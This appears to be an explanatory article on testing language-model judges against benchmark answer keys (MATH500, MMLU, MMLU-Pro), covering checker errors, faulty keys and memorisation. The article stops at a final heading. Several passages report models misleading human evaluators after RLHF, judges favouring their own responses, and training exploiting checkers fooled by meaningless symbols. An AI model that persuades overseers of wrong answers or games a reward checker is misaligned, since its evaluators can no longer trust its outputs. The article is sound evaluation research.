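# Testing language-model judges against answer keys: MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+

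## What it means to test a judge against an answer key

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers built these models to write, and now also use them to evaluate what other models have written. A model used this way is called a judge. It receives a question with one or two responses and outputs a verdict. The verdict on a single response is whether it is good, and the verdict on a pair is first better, second better, or tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its common name, LLM-as-a-judge.

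Language-model judges are attractive mostly because they are far cheaper than human readers and can work without breaks. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists their main uses. Judges rank models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and supply a signal for training new models. Some developers also hope to use them for oversight, which means checking other models' work in fields where human review is expensive or needs rare expertise. A bad judge can put some models in the wrong order on a leaderboard, and in training it passes its mistakes on to the next model.

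Training often relies on a reward model, which is closely related to a judge. In the usual recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between responses, fit a model that predicts those choices, and then train a language model to produce responses that the fitted model scores highly. A reward model gives each response a number, while a judge typically gives a verdict in words. The distinction is becoming less clear, as Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *JudgeBench*, because a judge's verdicts can also serve as the training signal. The difference hardly matters for testing, because whichever of two responses scores higher counts as the reward model's choice.

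A judge can assess one response on its own or compare two. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), judges read one answer to a trivia question alongside reference answers and replied with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Other judges give a response marks out of ten. Comparing two responses is often easier than scoring either one, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. However, the number of possible pairings grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Most of the work on judge accuracy in the following sections uses pairs.

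### Insight or bias

Suppose a judge reads two essays on the causes of the First World War and picks the longer one. The longer essay may cover more of the causes, or the judge may simply favour length. The verdict alone doesn't show which, and there is no official ranking of the two essays to check it against.

Zheng and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they asked whether judges favour their own writing. Compared with human raters, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate 10% higher, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the judges were biased or the responses had merits that the human raters missed. More data of the same kind would not have helped much. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that in comparison data alone, the quality of the responses and the judge's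 taste in presentation are "perfectly confounded", because the same verdicts could come from a judge that recognises quality or one that prefers elaborate prose. Separating the two requires information from outside the verdicts.

One way to get that information is to construct responses whose relative quality is known. Zheng and colleagues took 23 responses that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding anything, and pasted the reworded list in front of the original. The new response was longer but no more informative, so any preference for it was a mistake. Among the 2023 models they tested, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each made that mistake 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 made it 8.7% of the time. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer responses in cheap models and none in frontier models. Because judges differ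 this much, nobody can assume from the literature that a particular judge has a bias or lacks it, so that judge has to be tested.

Padding a list tests for one known weakness, though. A general test needs a general standard of what the right verdict would have been.

### Agreement with human raters

Researchers have traditionally tested judges by comparing their verdicts with people's. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and called the set MT-Bench. Six models answered them, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of responses. Excluding ties, GPT-4's verdicts matched a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random verdicts. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and many researchers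 took this as justification for using judges in place of human raters.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) still describes alignment with human judgments as the typical way to validate a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathers 13 studies that compared judges with human experts and finds agreement between 66% and 96%, with a median of 83%.

How much an 83% means depends on how good a standard the human raters are. On easy factual material they are excellent. Thakur and colleagues had three people mark answers to trivia questions, and each agreed with the majority about 98.5% of the time. People agree much less on matters of taste. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three collections of human ratings that software researchers use to test judges. In one, six people rated commit messages, the short notes that programmers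 attach to a change in code, from 0 to 4. On how well a message captured the change, all six gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases. For nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Researchers usually take the median of such ratings and treat it as the truth, a habit that He and colleagues call the "ground-truth illusion". A judge that departs from the median on a contested message may be giving a defensible rating.

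Disagreement is at least visible. The more serious trouble comes when raters agree and are wrong.

### Where raters go wrong

There is plenty of evidence that human approval of an answer is associated with its length and formatting. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer of two answers won 72% of 999 decisive human votes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any feature examined. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 votes from a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Holding the model and other measured features fixed, a response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning, and a response one standard deviation longer had 8.3% better odds. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds that in votes from Chatbot Arena,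 an older site of the same kind, structured formatting and verbosity are both more strongly associated with winning than factual correctness is.

All this doesn't prove that people are biased. A longer answer may be more complete, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, and a well-formatted one may be easier to use. This is the same problem as with essays, except that people are now the judges. Showing that they made an error would require a case where somebody knows independently that the response they approved was wrong.

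In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write the same kinds of text in a confident or hesitant tone. They asked crowdworkers to flag factual errors, then carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers flagged too few errors, and missed more of them when the text sounded confident. The researchers admit that their own annotations are imperfect, but those imperfections do not easily explain the direction of the effect.

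*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators against an answer key. The evaluators read a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer, and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Other people had settled on the correct answers without a time limit. Before RLHF, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers. After RLHF with a reward model that imitated human evaluations, they accepted 65.1%, although the model had barely improved at the task, so training on human approval had made its errors more persuasive. The exact percentages will not carry over to other settings, because the models were small and three minutes is short for a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), though much rating is also done in a hurry.

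*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that more time alone would not fix this. Its participants lacked expertise in the subject but could check a model's long answers through online research. They became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

Expertise does help. For Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 judges with a background in olympiad mathematics graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. On the proofs that two people graded, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each grader errs independently with probability p, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so that

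(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives an error rate p of about 5%. That is a very respectable figure for hard mathematics. Independence is a generous assumption, however. Most of the disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and an error that is easy for one expert to overlook is presumably easy for the other, in which case the two agree and nobody notices. The work also took four weeks and people of a kind that few projects can recruit.

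Human agreement is a good standard when the material is easy or the raters are expert and patient. It is weakest when ordinary raters face difficult material. Tan and colleagues' main complaint about earlier tests of judges is that, on hard tasks, crowdworkers may favour whichever answer seems more plausible or is longer. A judge with the same weakness would then score well because it agrees with them.

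### Marking by program

Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' mistakes only because every question had a known answer. Judges can be tested the same way, using a benchmark whose questions have definite answers. The benchmark's answer key is the set of reference answers or tests that define what counts as right. Models respond to the questions, and a program called a checker compares each response with the key and marks it right or wrong. The judge is then shown one right and one wrong response to the same question, without the key, to see which it prefers. People still do the hard thinking, but they do it once, when they write the key, and no one has to read the thousands of responses.

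Suppose the question is "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve pens cost?" and the answer in the key is 8. One model responds that twelve pens make four groups of three, and that four groups at £2 each cost £8. A second model gives a more elaborate response, with each step on its own line and the total in bold. It divides £2 by three, rounds the price per pen to £0.67, and multiplies by twelve to get £8.04. The checker extracts the two final answers, compares them with the key, and marks the first response right and the second wrong.

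The judge now reads the question and both responses. A verdict of "first better" scores one, because the checker marked the first response right, and "second better" scores zero. In the method of Chen and colleagues, a tie also scores zero, because the judge has not picked the right response. One wrong verdict reveals little about its cause. The tidy layout may have influenced the judge, or it may have followed the arithmetic but missed the rounding, or favoured whichever response came second. But the answer key does establish that the verdict is wrong, which was not possible for the verdict on the two essays. Averaging the scores over several hundred such pairs gives the judge's accuracy.

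Earlier judges, at least, failed on sums like this one. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, presenting the responses to each in two orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. In one case it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the responses it was judging misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 answer each question first and included that answer in the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Supplying a reference is sensible when the goal is good verdicts. When the goal is to test the judge, the answer key has to be withheld, because a judge that has it only needs to match one answer with another.

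Testing a judge against an answer key assumes that a competent reader would prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should first prefer responses that address what was asked, then those that are correct, and only then those with better style. If a model is asked for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. "Madrid" is better than "Barcelona" because it is correct, however well the wrong answer is phrased. This ordering is a proposal about what judges ought to value. Hardly anyone would dispute it for a sum or a capital city, but it is open to doubt for other kinds of request.

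Some evidence suggests that judges' verdicts follow correctness even without instructions to assess it. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) ranked models on five benchmarks with definite answers, once by accuracy and once by a judge's pairwise verdicts. The two rankings were close on all five, with a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is less reassuring about single verdicts than about rankings, because a ranking pools many verdicts and can be right even when a fair number of them are wrong. In the 60% of pairs where both responses were right or both were wrong, the judges relied on superficial cues.

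### Three benchmarks, three checkers

Chen and colleagues tested judges on three benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems from the larger MATH collection, and its checker compares final answers with the key. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects, so the checker only has to compare the chosen option with the key. MBPP+ asks for short Python programs, which the checker runs against tests.

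One reason to use three benchmarks is that they test different skills. A judge has to follow a derivation in MATH500, know a fact in MMLU and work out what a piece of code will do in MBPP+. It may be good at one of these and poor at another.

The other reason is that checkers make mistakes too. When Tan and colleagues built their own test pairs, they found correct solutions that the automatic check had marked wrong because of minor formatting. A multiple-choice checker gives full credit to a lucky guess, and a check that runs a program can pass faulty code if the tests never trigger the fault. If a judge looks poor on one benchmark, the checker may be to blame, but that is much less likely when the judge looks poor on all three, because the checkers have so few errors in common.

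## MATH500: marking a mathematical answer

MATH500 consists of the problems left over after researchers at OpenAI used most of the MATH benchmark for training. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, and set aside 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and a worked solution that ends in a boxed answer.

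One problem gives Tom a red marble, a green marble, a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and asks how many different groups of two he can choose. He can take two yellows, which is one group, or two marbles of different colours, which makes six more, so the answer is 7. The problem requires only school mathematics, but no ready-made formula gives the answer. In a small trial, participants had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The best language model at the time scored 6.9% on the full test.

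Two years later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to check solutions to MATH problems. They worried about overfitting to the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500. They drew those 500 uniformly at random, and the mix of subjects and difficulty levels is close to that of the full test set. Nobody picked the problems for quality, although Chen and colleagues call MATH500 a "curated" subset. Any faults in the full MATH test set probably occur in MATH500 at about the same rate.

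### From response to mark

A checker for MATH500 extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a standard notation, and compares it with the reference answer.

By convention, models put their final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command for drawing a box around an expression in LaTeX, the language mathematicians use to typeset their work. The checker extracts only what is in the box. A mark on MATH500 therefore measures only whether a model got the right final answer to a school-competition problem. As Lightman and colleagues acknowledged, a response with faulty reasoning gets full credit if its final answer is right.

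A response that contains the right answer can also fail at this step if it has no box or hit a length limit before reaching one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checker errors and report that changing the extraction method alone can move a model's MATH score by up to 10 points. Researchers also differ over how to treat unfinished responses. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) leaves them out of the analysis instead of counting them as wrong.

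The next step removes differences of notation. Hendrycks and colleagues made this easier by writing the answer key in a fixed style, with probabilities as reduced fractions, polynomials in decreasing order of degree, and 5x in place of 5*x. Their checker ignores spaces, lets a response include or omit units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and accepts factors in any order, so 4(x+1)(x−1) matches 4(x−1)(x+1). They believed these rules covered nearly all the ways two answers could be equivalent in practice.

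After extracting the answer, the simplest checkers compare it with the reference answer character by character. Others parse both as mathematical expressions and use an algebra program such as SymPy to test whether they are equal. Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX for one half, and a response ends in `\boxed{0.5}`. A checker that normalises decimals turns the extracted 0.5 into `\frac{1}{2}`, and the strings match. Without normalisation, a checker can still mark the response correct by comparing values, but one that only compares strings marks it wrong.

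Many researchers no longer use the original checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes three popular replacements. The checker in the model-training package Verl mostly matches strings, while Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify also interpret LaTeX. Two studies that report accuracy on MATH500 can therefore mark the same response differently.

### How a right answer loses its mark

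Each row below pairs a reference answer with an equivalent answer that a rule-based checker can reject.

| Reference answer | Final answer in the response | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | fraction or decimal |
| {1, 2} | {2, 1} | order in which the members of a set appear |
| (2, ∞) | x > 2 | interval or inequality |
| 12 cm | 12 | missing unit |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | choice of unit |
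| π/4 | 45° | radians or degrees |
| 1/2 | 1/2. | full stop inside the box |

An examiner would accept either 12 or 12 cm when the question asks for a length in centimetres, although the two are strictly different. Hendrycks and colleagues' rules already deal with decimals and missing units, so a checker that fails on those lacks a capability the original had. Angles are harder to check. Huang and colleagues found 45° marked wrong against π/4, and a checker can match the two only if it takes into account that the question is about an angle.

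Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such failures systematically. The audit started from 4,990 reference answers, about three-fifths of them from MATH and two other collections and the rest synthetic. Xin rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection of a rewritten answer is a checker error and needs no adjudication. Across four checker configurations, acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, or from 57.5% to 88.3% without the synthetic answers. Two of the configurations were settings of the same program, Math-Verify, and they gave different verdicts on half of the rewritten answers.

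Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. The default setting also rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets. A string-based checker from the DeepSeek-Math project rejected 25.4% of answers rewritten from fractions to decimals or the reverse. A fourth checker never rejected a right answer, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, and an experimenter has to decide how to count those.

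Xin's percentages are not error rates for real responses, because models put a full stop inside the box far less often than the audit did, and sets and intervals together made up only 0.1% of the answers taken from existing collections. The audit does show that a checker's error rate applies to a particular program in a particular setting, and published accuracy figures almost never include those details.

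### How a wrong answer passes

Rule-based checkers accept wrong answers much less often than they reject correct ones, but Xin found one clear example. The checker that sometimes returned no verdict also treats two numbers as equal when they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. This is a sensible allowance for rounding, but it means that if a problem asks for the number of ways to do something and the answer is 10,000, a response of 10,001 passes. In tests with answers that were off by one, this checker accepted none when the reference answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The other three configurations accepted none at any size.

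### How often checkers err on real responses

Huang and colleagues collected 2,000 model responses to problems from each of four mathematical collections, including MATH. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared every response with the reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. Two people labelled a sample of 1,000, partly from a further collection of science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The researchers used these labels to test the three rule-based checkers on responses from a strong open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On MATH, nearly everything the checkers accepted was correct, but Verl's checker rejected 8% of the correct responses and the other two rejected about 5% each. On Skywork-OR1, a harder collection, the three checkers rejected between 12% and 22% of the correct responses.

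Gupta and Joshi report a measurement on MATH500 by Cai and colleagues, whose rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. So a rule-based checker probably rejects between 5% and 10% of correct responses on this benchmark.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, report a figure that looks far worse. They had a model answer the problems in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed a rule-based check. Two other language models marked these again, and the researchers counted a response as right only if both accepted it. By that standard, 38.5% were right. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the model's answer or the key, formatting, and notation, such as an inequality where the key had an interval.

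The two results mostly measure different things. Huang and colleagues' 5% is a share of the right responses, while Xu and colleagues' 38.5% is a share of the rejected ones. When a model solves most problems, few responses are rejected, so even a small number of right ones can make up a large share of them. Huang and colleagues' data show this. They also tested checkers on only the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, and included a baseline that guessed at random. On MATH, 24% of the responses that the baseline called right were right. Because the baseline chose at random, about a quarter of all the responses that Math-Verify had rejected on MATH were right.

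For a test of judges, the most important error rate is the share of rejected responses that are actually right, because the "wrong" response in every differing pair is one the checker rejected. If that response is actually right, the judge is choosing between two right responses and can only match the checker by luck. The problem grows as models improve, because a stronger model makes fewer real mistakes and the checker's mistakes then account for a larger share of the rejections. Huang and colleagues also found that rule-based checkers reject more right responses from stronger models, which solve complicated problems whose answers are harder to match.

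### Using a language model as the checker

One remedy is to have a language model compare the final answer with the reference answer. This is easier than judging, which has to be done without the reference. Whether it works depends heavily on the model. On MATH500, Cai and colleagues' model-based checker accepted 33.6% of the wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, both higher rates than the rule-based checker's. In Huang and colleagues' test on MATH, by contrast, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as Math-Verify. It rejected 4.6% of the right responses, and 99.7% of the responses it accepted were right. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters rejected 22% of the right responses, partly because it overthought simple cases.

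Huang and colleagues got the best results by running Math-Verify first and passing only the responses it rejected to a small model trained to check answers. On MATH, this combination wrongly rejected 0.4% of the correct responses, compared with 4.9% for Math-Verify alone, and 99.7% of the responses it accepted were still correct.

Nonsense can fool model-based checkers, a weakness that rules mostly lack. Meaningless symbols, such as a lone bracket in place of an answer, got past Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 29.7% of trials. This is a serious problem in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever earns a reward. It matters less for a fixed set of responses from models that weren't trained against the checker. Independence is the more relevant concern when testing judges, because the answer key was supposed to provide a standard that didn't rely on language models, and a model-based checker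 makes marking partly rely on one. The combined method limits this reliance by using the model only for cases that the rules reject.

Rule-based checkers do well on MATH partly because its answers are short and tidy. *General-Reasoner* (2025) covers many subjects, including physics and engineering, where answers can be lists or phrases. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash marked correct, a checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2%.

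### Errors in the key

A perfect checker would still reproduce any mistakes in the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) documents wrong labels in fifteen benchmarks. In one problem from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, and the key has 9 instead of 6.

*ASyMOB* (2025) estimates the rate of labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematical benchmarks at up to 5–10%. In one example, from OlympiadBench, the worked solution correctly ends in ½√x, but the final-answer field has a stray comma, "½, √x". A program that compares responses with that field will fail every correct one.

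There seems to be no published count of wrong reference answers in MATH500. The 5–10% figure is an upper range for other benchmarks, so it would be a mistake to apply it here. Even a few wrong answers would matter, because one can reverse a pair, so that a judge that picks the correct response loses the point. A missed equivalence does less harm, since both responses in the pair are then right.

### Scores and memorised problems

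Hendrycks and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, if the trend of the time continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH. But by 2023 Lightman and colleagues had reached 78.2% on the 500 problems by using a reward model to choose the best of many attempts at each. Huang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 64.6% to 86.2% on MATH500 through further training. Leading models are far stronger and presumably answer nearly all of the 500 correctly. A benchmark in this state is saturated, and it yields few differing pairs from strong models.

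Some of the high scores also reflect memorization. MATH problems and their solutions have been online for years, and Lightman and colleagues already thought it likely that some were in their models' training data. They removed the copies they could detect but could not rule out reworded ones.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization by giving a model the first part of each MATH500 problem and letting it continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", even though the prompt doesn't mention 2²⁴. It then gave the correct answer, 7.

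Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Given the first 40%, it reproduced 39.2% of the endings. With the 60% prompts, Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, reproduced 3.8% of the endings and answered 2.4% of the problems correctly.

Results on newer problems make it hard to believe that Qwen reproduces the endings of problems simply because it is better at mathematics and so better at guessing them. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, the same Qwen model reproduced none of the endings from 60% prompts. It reproduced 20% of the endings for the 2024 AIME and none for the 2025 AIME, although the competition's style hardly changes from one year to the next. Each AIME set has just 30 problems, so the 20% is only six endings, but the pattern is what we would expect from memorisation rather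 than skill.

What this memorisation explains is still disputed. Other researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and seen its MATH500 accuracy rise by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the right answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise from random rewards to contamination, arguing that training merely helped the model retrieve answers it had already stored. When they repeated the experiment on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled because other studies point to details of the training algorithm or the strength of the original model. Those explanations concern the effect of random rewards, and none of them accounts for a model reciting the second half of a problem.

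Contamination can distort a test of judges as well as a test of solvers. A judge that has memorised the answer to a problem can pick the right response without following either derivation, and its judge accuracy will then overstate how well it would do on new problems. Wu and colleagues did not test judging, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it is a reasonable concern for Chen and colleagues' results. Five of their eleven main judges are Qwen2.5 models, and even the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which has less mathematical training than the Math version, completed 21.2% of the MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each. Their other judges include Llama-3.1-8B, which shows little sign of having memorised the set, so a gap between the two families on MATH500 may be partly due to contamination.

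## MMLU: marking a multiple-choice answer

Every MMLU answer is one of four letters, so a checker never has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the year before several of them published MATH, to measure how much knowledge a model had picked up from its training text. They chose multiple choice because free text is hard to evaluate.

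MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. The test set contains 14,079 of them, at least 100 per subject, and the rest are used as worked examples or to adjust settings. Each question has four options, and the answer key gives one letter. University students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing examination, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books.

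One of the easier questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer in the key is B, 76. Many other questions require specialist training. Crowdworkers without it scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the smaller versions scored around 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

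### Finding the letter

In the original procedure, the models wrote no explanation. The prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers took whichever of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability as the next token. That works for ranking models, but it gives a judge only a letter to read.

Chen and colleagues therefore asked for a written solution. They instructed models to make their best guess if they could not determine the answer, and to end with a fixed sentence containing the chosen letter between double dollar signs. The checker only has to find that letter and compare it with the key. To save computing time, they used a random sample of 1,000 test questions, after finding in preliminary trials that a larger sample made almost no difference.

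Models don't always follow such instructions. A response that ends "so the list has 76 numbers" is correct but has no letter to extract. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a harder successor to MMLU, uses a program that searches for a letter after "answer is", then for one after "Answer:". If both searches fail, it picks an option at random. This does little harm to a model's average score when such failures are rare. It is worse in a test of judges, because the mark then has nothing to do with the response that the judge reads. Dropping the response would be safer.

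As on MATH500, the reasoning doesn't affect the mark. A response that counts the list correctly but writes A by mistake gets no credit, while one that miscounts but ends with B gets full credit.

### How many right answers are lucky

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Out of 1,000 questions it knows 600 and guesses on 400, and a quarter of the guesses, about 100, will be right. The checker marks 700 responses right, and one in seven of those is a lucky guess. In general, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses among n options has an expected task accuracy of

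k + (1 − k)/n.

Assuming that the model guesses blindly is a simplification. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, which would raise the number of lucky answers from 100 to 200. These guesses involve some knowledge, but their explanations may still be worthless.

Lucky guesses can be much more common in differing pairs than among right responses in general. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing, and guess on the other 400. If the questions one model guesses on are unrelated to those the other guesses on, they will produce about 420 differing pairs, and the right response will be a guess in 60 of them. If both models guess on the same 400 questions, every differing pair will come from those questions. One guess will be right and the other wrong on three-eighths of them, which gives 150 pairs, and the right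 response will be a lucky guess in all of them. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between, since a question that is obscure to one model is often obscure to another.

A judge that can answer the question itself can still pick the correct response in such a pair, but if it decides by comparing the explanations, both of them may be made up.

### Wrong and ambiguous keys

A good explanation can also be marked wrong because the question is faulty. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, a set of 5,700 questions called MMLU-Redux. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key named that option. They traced the question to its original source where possible, and otherwise looked for evidence in sources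 such as textbooks and government websites.

After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have a fault.

| Fault | Estimated share of questions | How it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | the text refers to an "equation 16" that is missing |
| More than one right option | 1.54% | two options are logically equivalent |
| Wrong letter in the key | 1.42% | the original source has B and the key has C |
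| No right option | 0.62% | someone cut five options to four and lost the right one |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | a parsing error split one option into two |

The number of faulty questions varies widely by subject. Virology has the most, with 57 out of 100, and the answer key has the wrong letter for 33 of those. Logical fallacies has 26 faulty questions, college chemistry 25, professional law 18 and human sexuality 17. The experts found no faults in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

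Professional law has more faulty questions than virology, though a smaller share of its questions are faulty. The full test set has 1,534 law questions and only 166 virology questions. Scaling up from the samples gives about 275 faulty questions in law and 95 in virology, out of roughly 910 across the benchmark. In 11 of the 100 sampled law questions, the experts accepted more than one option. The law questions focus on the United States but don't clearly distinguish between jurisdictions, so a response can argue soundly for an option that is correct in one jurisdiction and still be marked wrong.

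Some of these decisions are matters of opinion. Three annotators labelled the same questions in five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa on whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The overall rate of 6.49% is therefore less precise than it looks.

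Faulty questions can still change which model looks best. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and ranked 16th, but it scored 93% on the sound questions alone and tied for first.

Later checks have been narrower. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* covers all 270 of MMLU's high-school mathematics questions. The researchers had several leading models answer them, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They found no wrong keys and only two unusable questions, one of which asks about a curve without giving its equations. This is consistent with MMLU-Redux, which found one fault among 100 questions in the same subject, but inspecting only the questions that a model got wrong would miss a faulty question on which every model agreed with the key.

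Finding faults without experts is harder. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) proposes automatic warning signs and tests them on 373 MMLU questions that the experts had labelled. Nine of the questions were faulty, and each warning sign flagged between two and four of those. Nine is a small sample, but a researcher who wants a clean set of MMLU questions should probably use the ones that people have checked.

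### Ten options in place of four

By 2024 the best models' MMLU scores were too close to tell the models apart, so Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro. They gave MMLU's questions to eight small models and removed the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They then added harder problems from an educational website and two collections of university-level science and mathematics questions, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 fields. Most questions have ten options, but 17% have fewer because reviewers removed faulty ones, and the average is 9.47.

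A blind guess is right 10% of the time on questions with all ten options, and about 11% of the time across the benchmark. On 1,000 ten-option questions, the model that can answer 60% without guessing would now get 40 more right by luck, instead of 100. Lucky guesses would make up one in sixteen of its correct answers, down from one in seven.

Adding options also increases the chance that one marked wrong is actually right. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro look for such options and human experts review what it found. In the questions taken from MMLU alone, they report 1,953 cases, along with 350 incorrect answers and 385 unsuitable questions.

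Gema and colleagues note that faults from the original MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro despite the review, and there is evidence that they have spread to tests of judges. Tan and colleagues took the answers for JudgeBench's knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected verdicts from 114 models on JudgeBench and other benchmarks. They flagged a question as probably mislabelled when stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with the key. This flagged 14 of the 97 knowledge pairs they analysed (14%), compared with 3% to 7% in JudgeBench's reasoning, mathematics and coding sections.

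A flag does not prove that the key is wrong, since strong models can all make the same plausible mistake. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, but that figure depends on the judgement of another language model, GPT-5.4. Even if a few of the 14 flags are false alarms, the rate is uncomfortably high for a set meant to catch judges' mistakes.

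MMLU-Pro is still attractive for testing judges. Capable models failed on it more often than on MMLU, so it can yield more differing pairs. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were about one percentage point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro.

The responses also give a judge more to examine. On MMLU, most models in 2024 did better answering directly than reasoning step by step. On MMLU-Pro, step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4o's performance by 19%. Wang and colleagues analysed 120 of GPT-4o's errors and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 12% to miscalculation and 35% to a lack of specialist knowledge. A careful judge could in principle find the reasoning and calculation errors, about half of the total, in the response itself.

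### Scores and contamination

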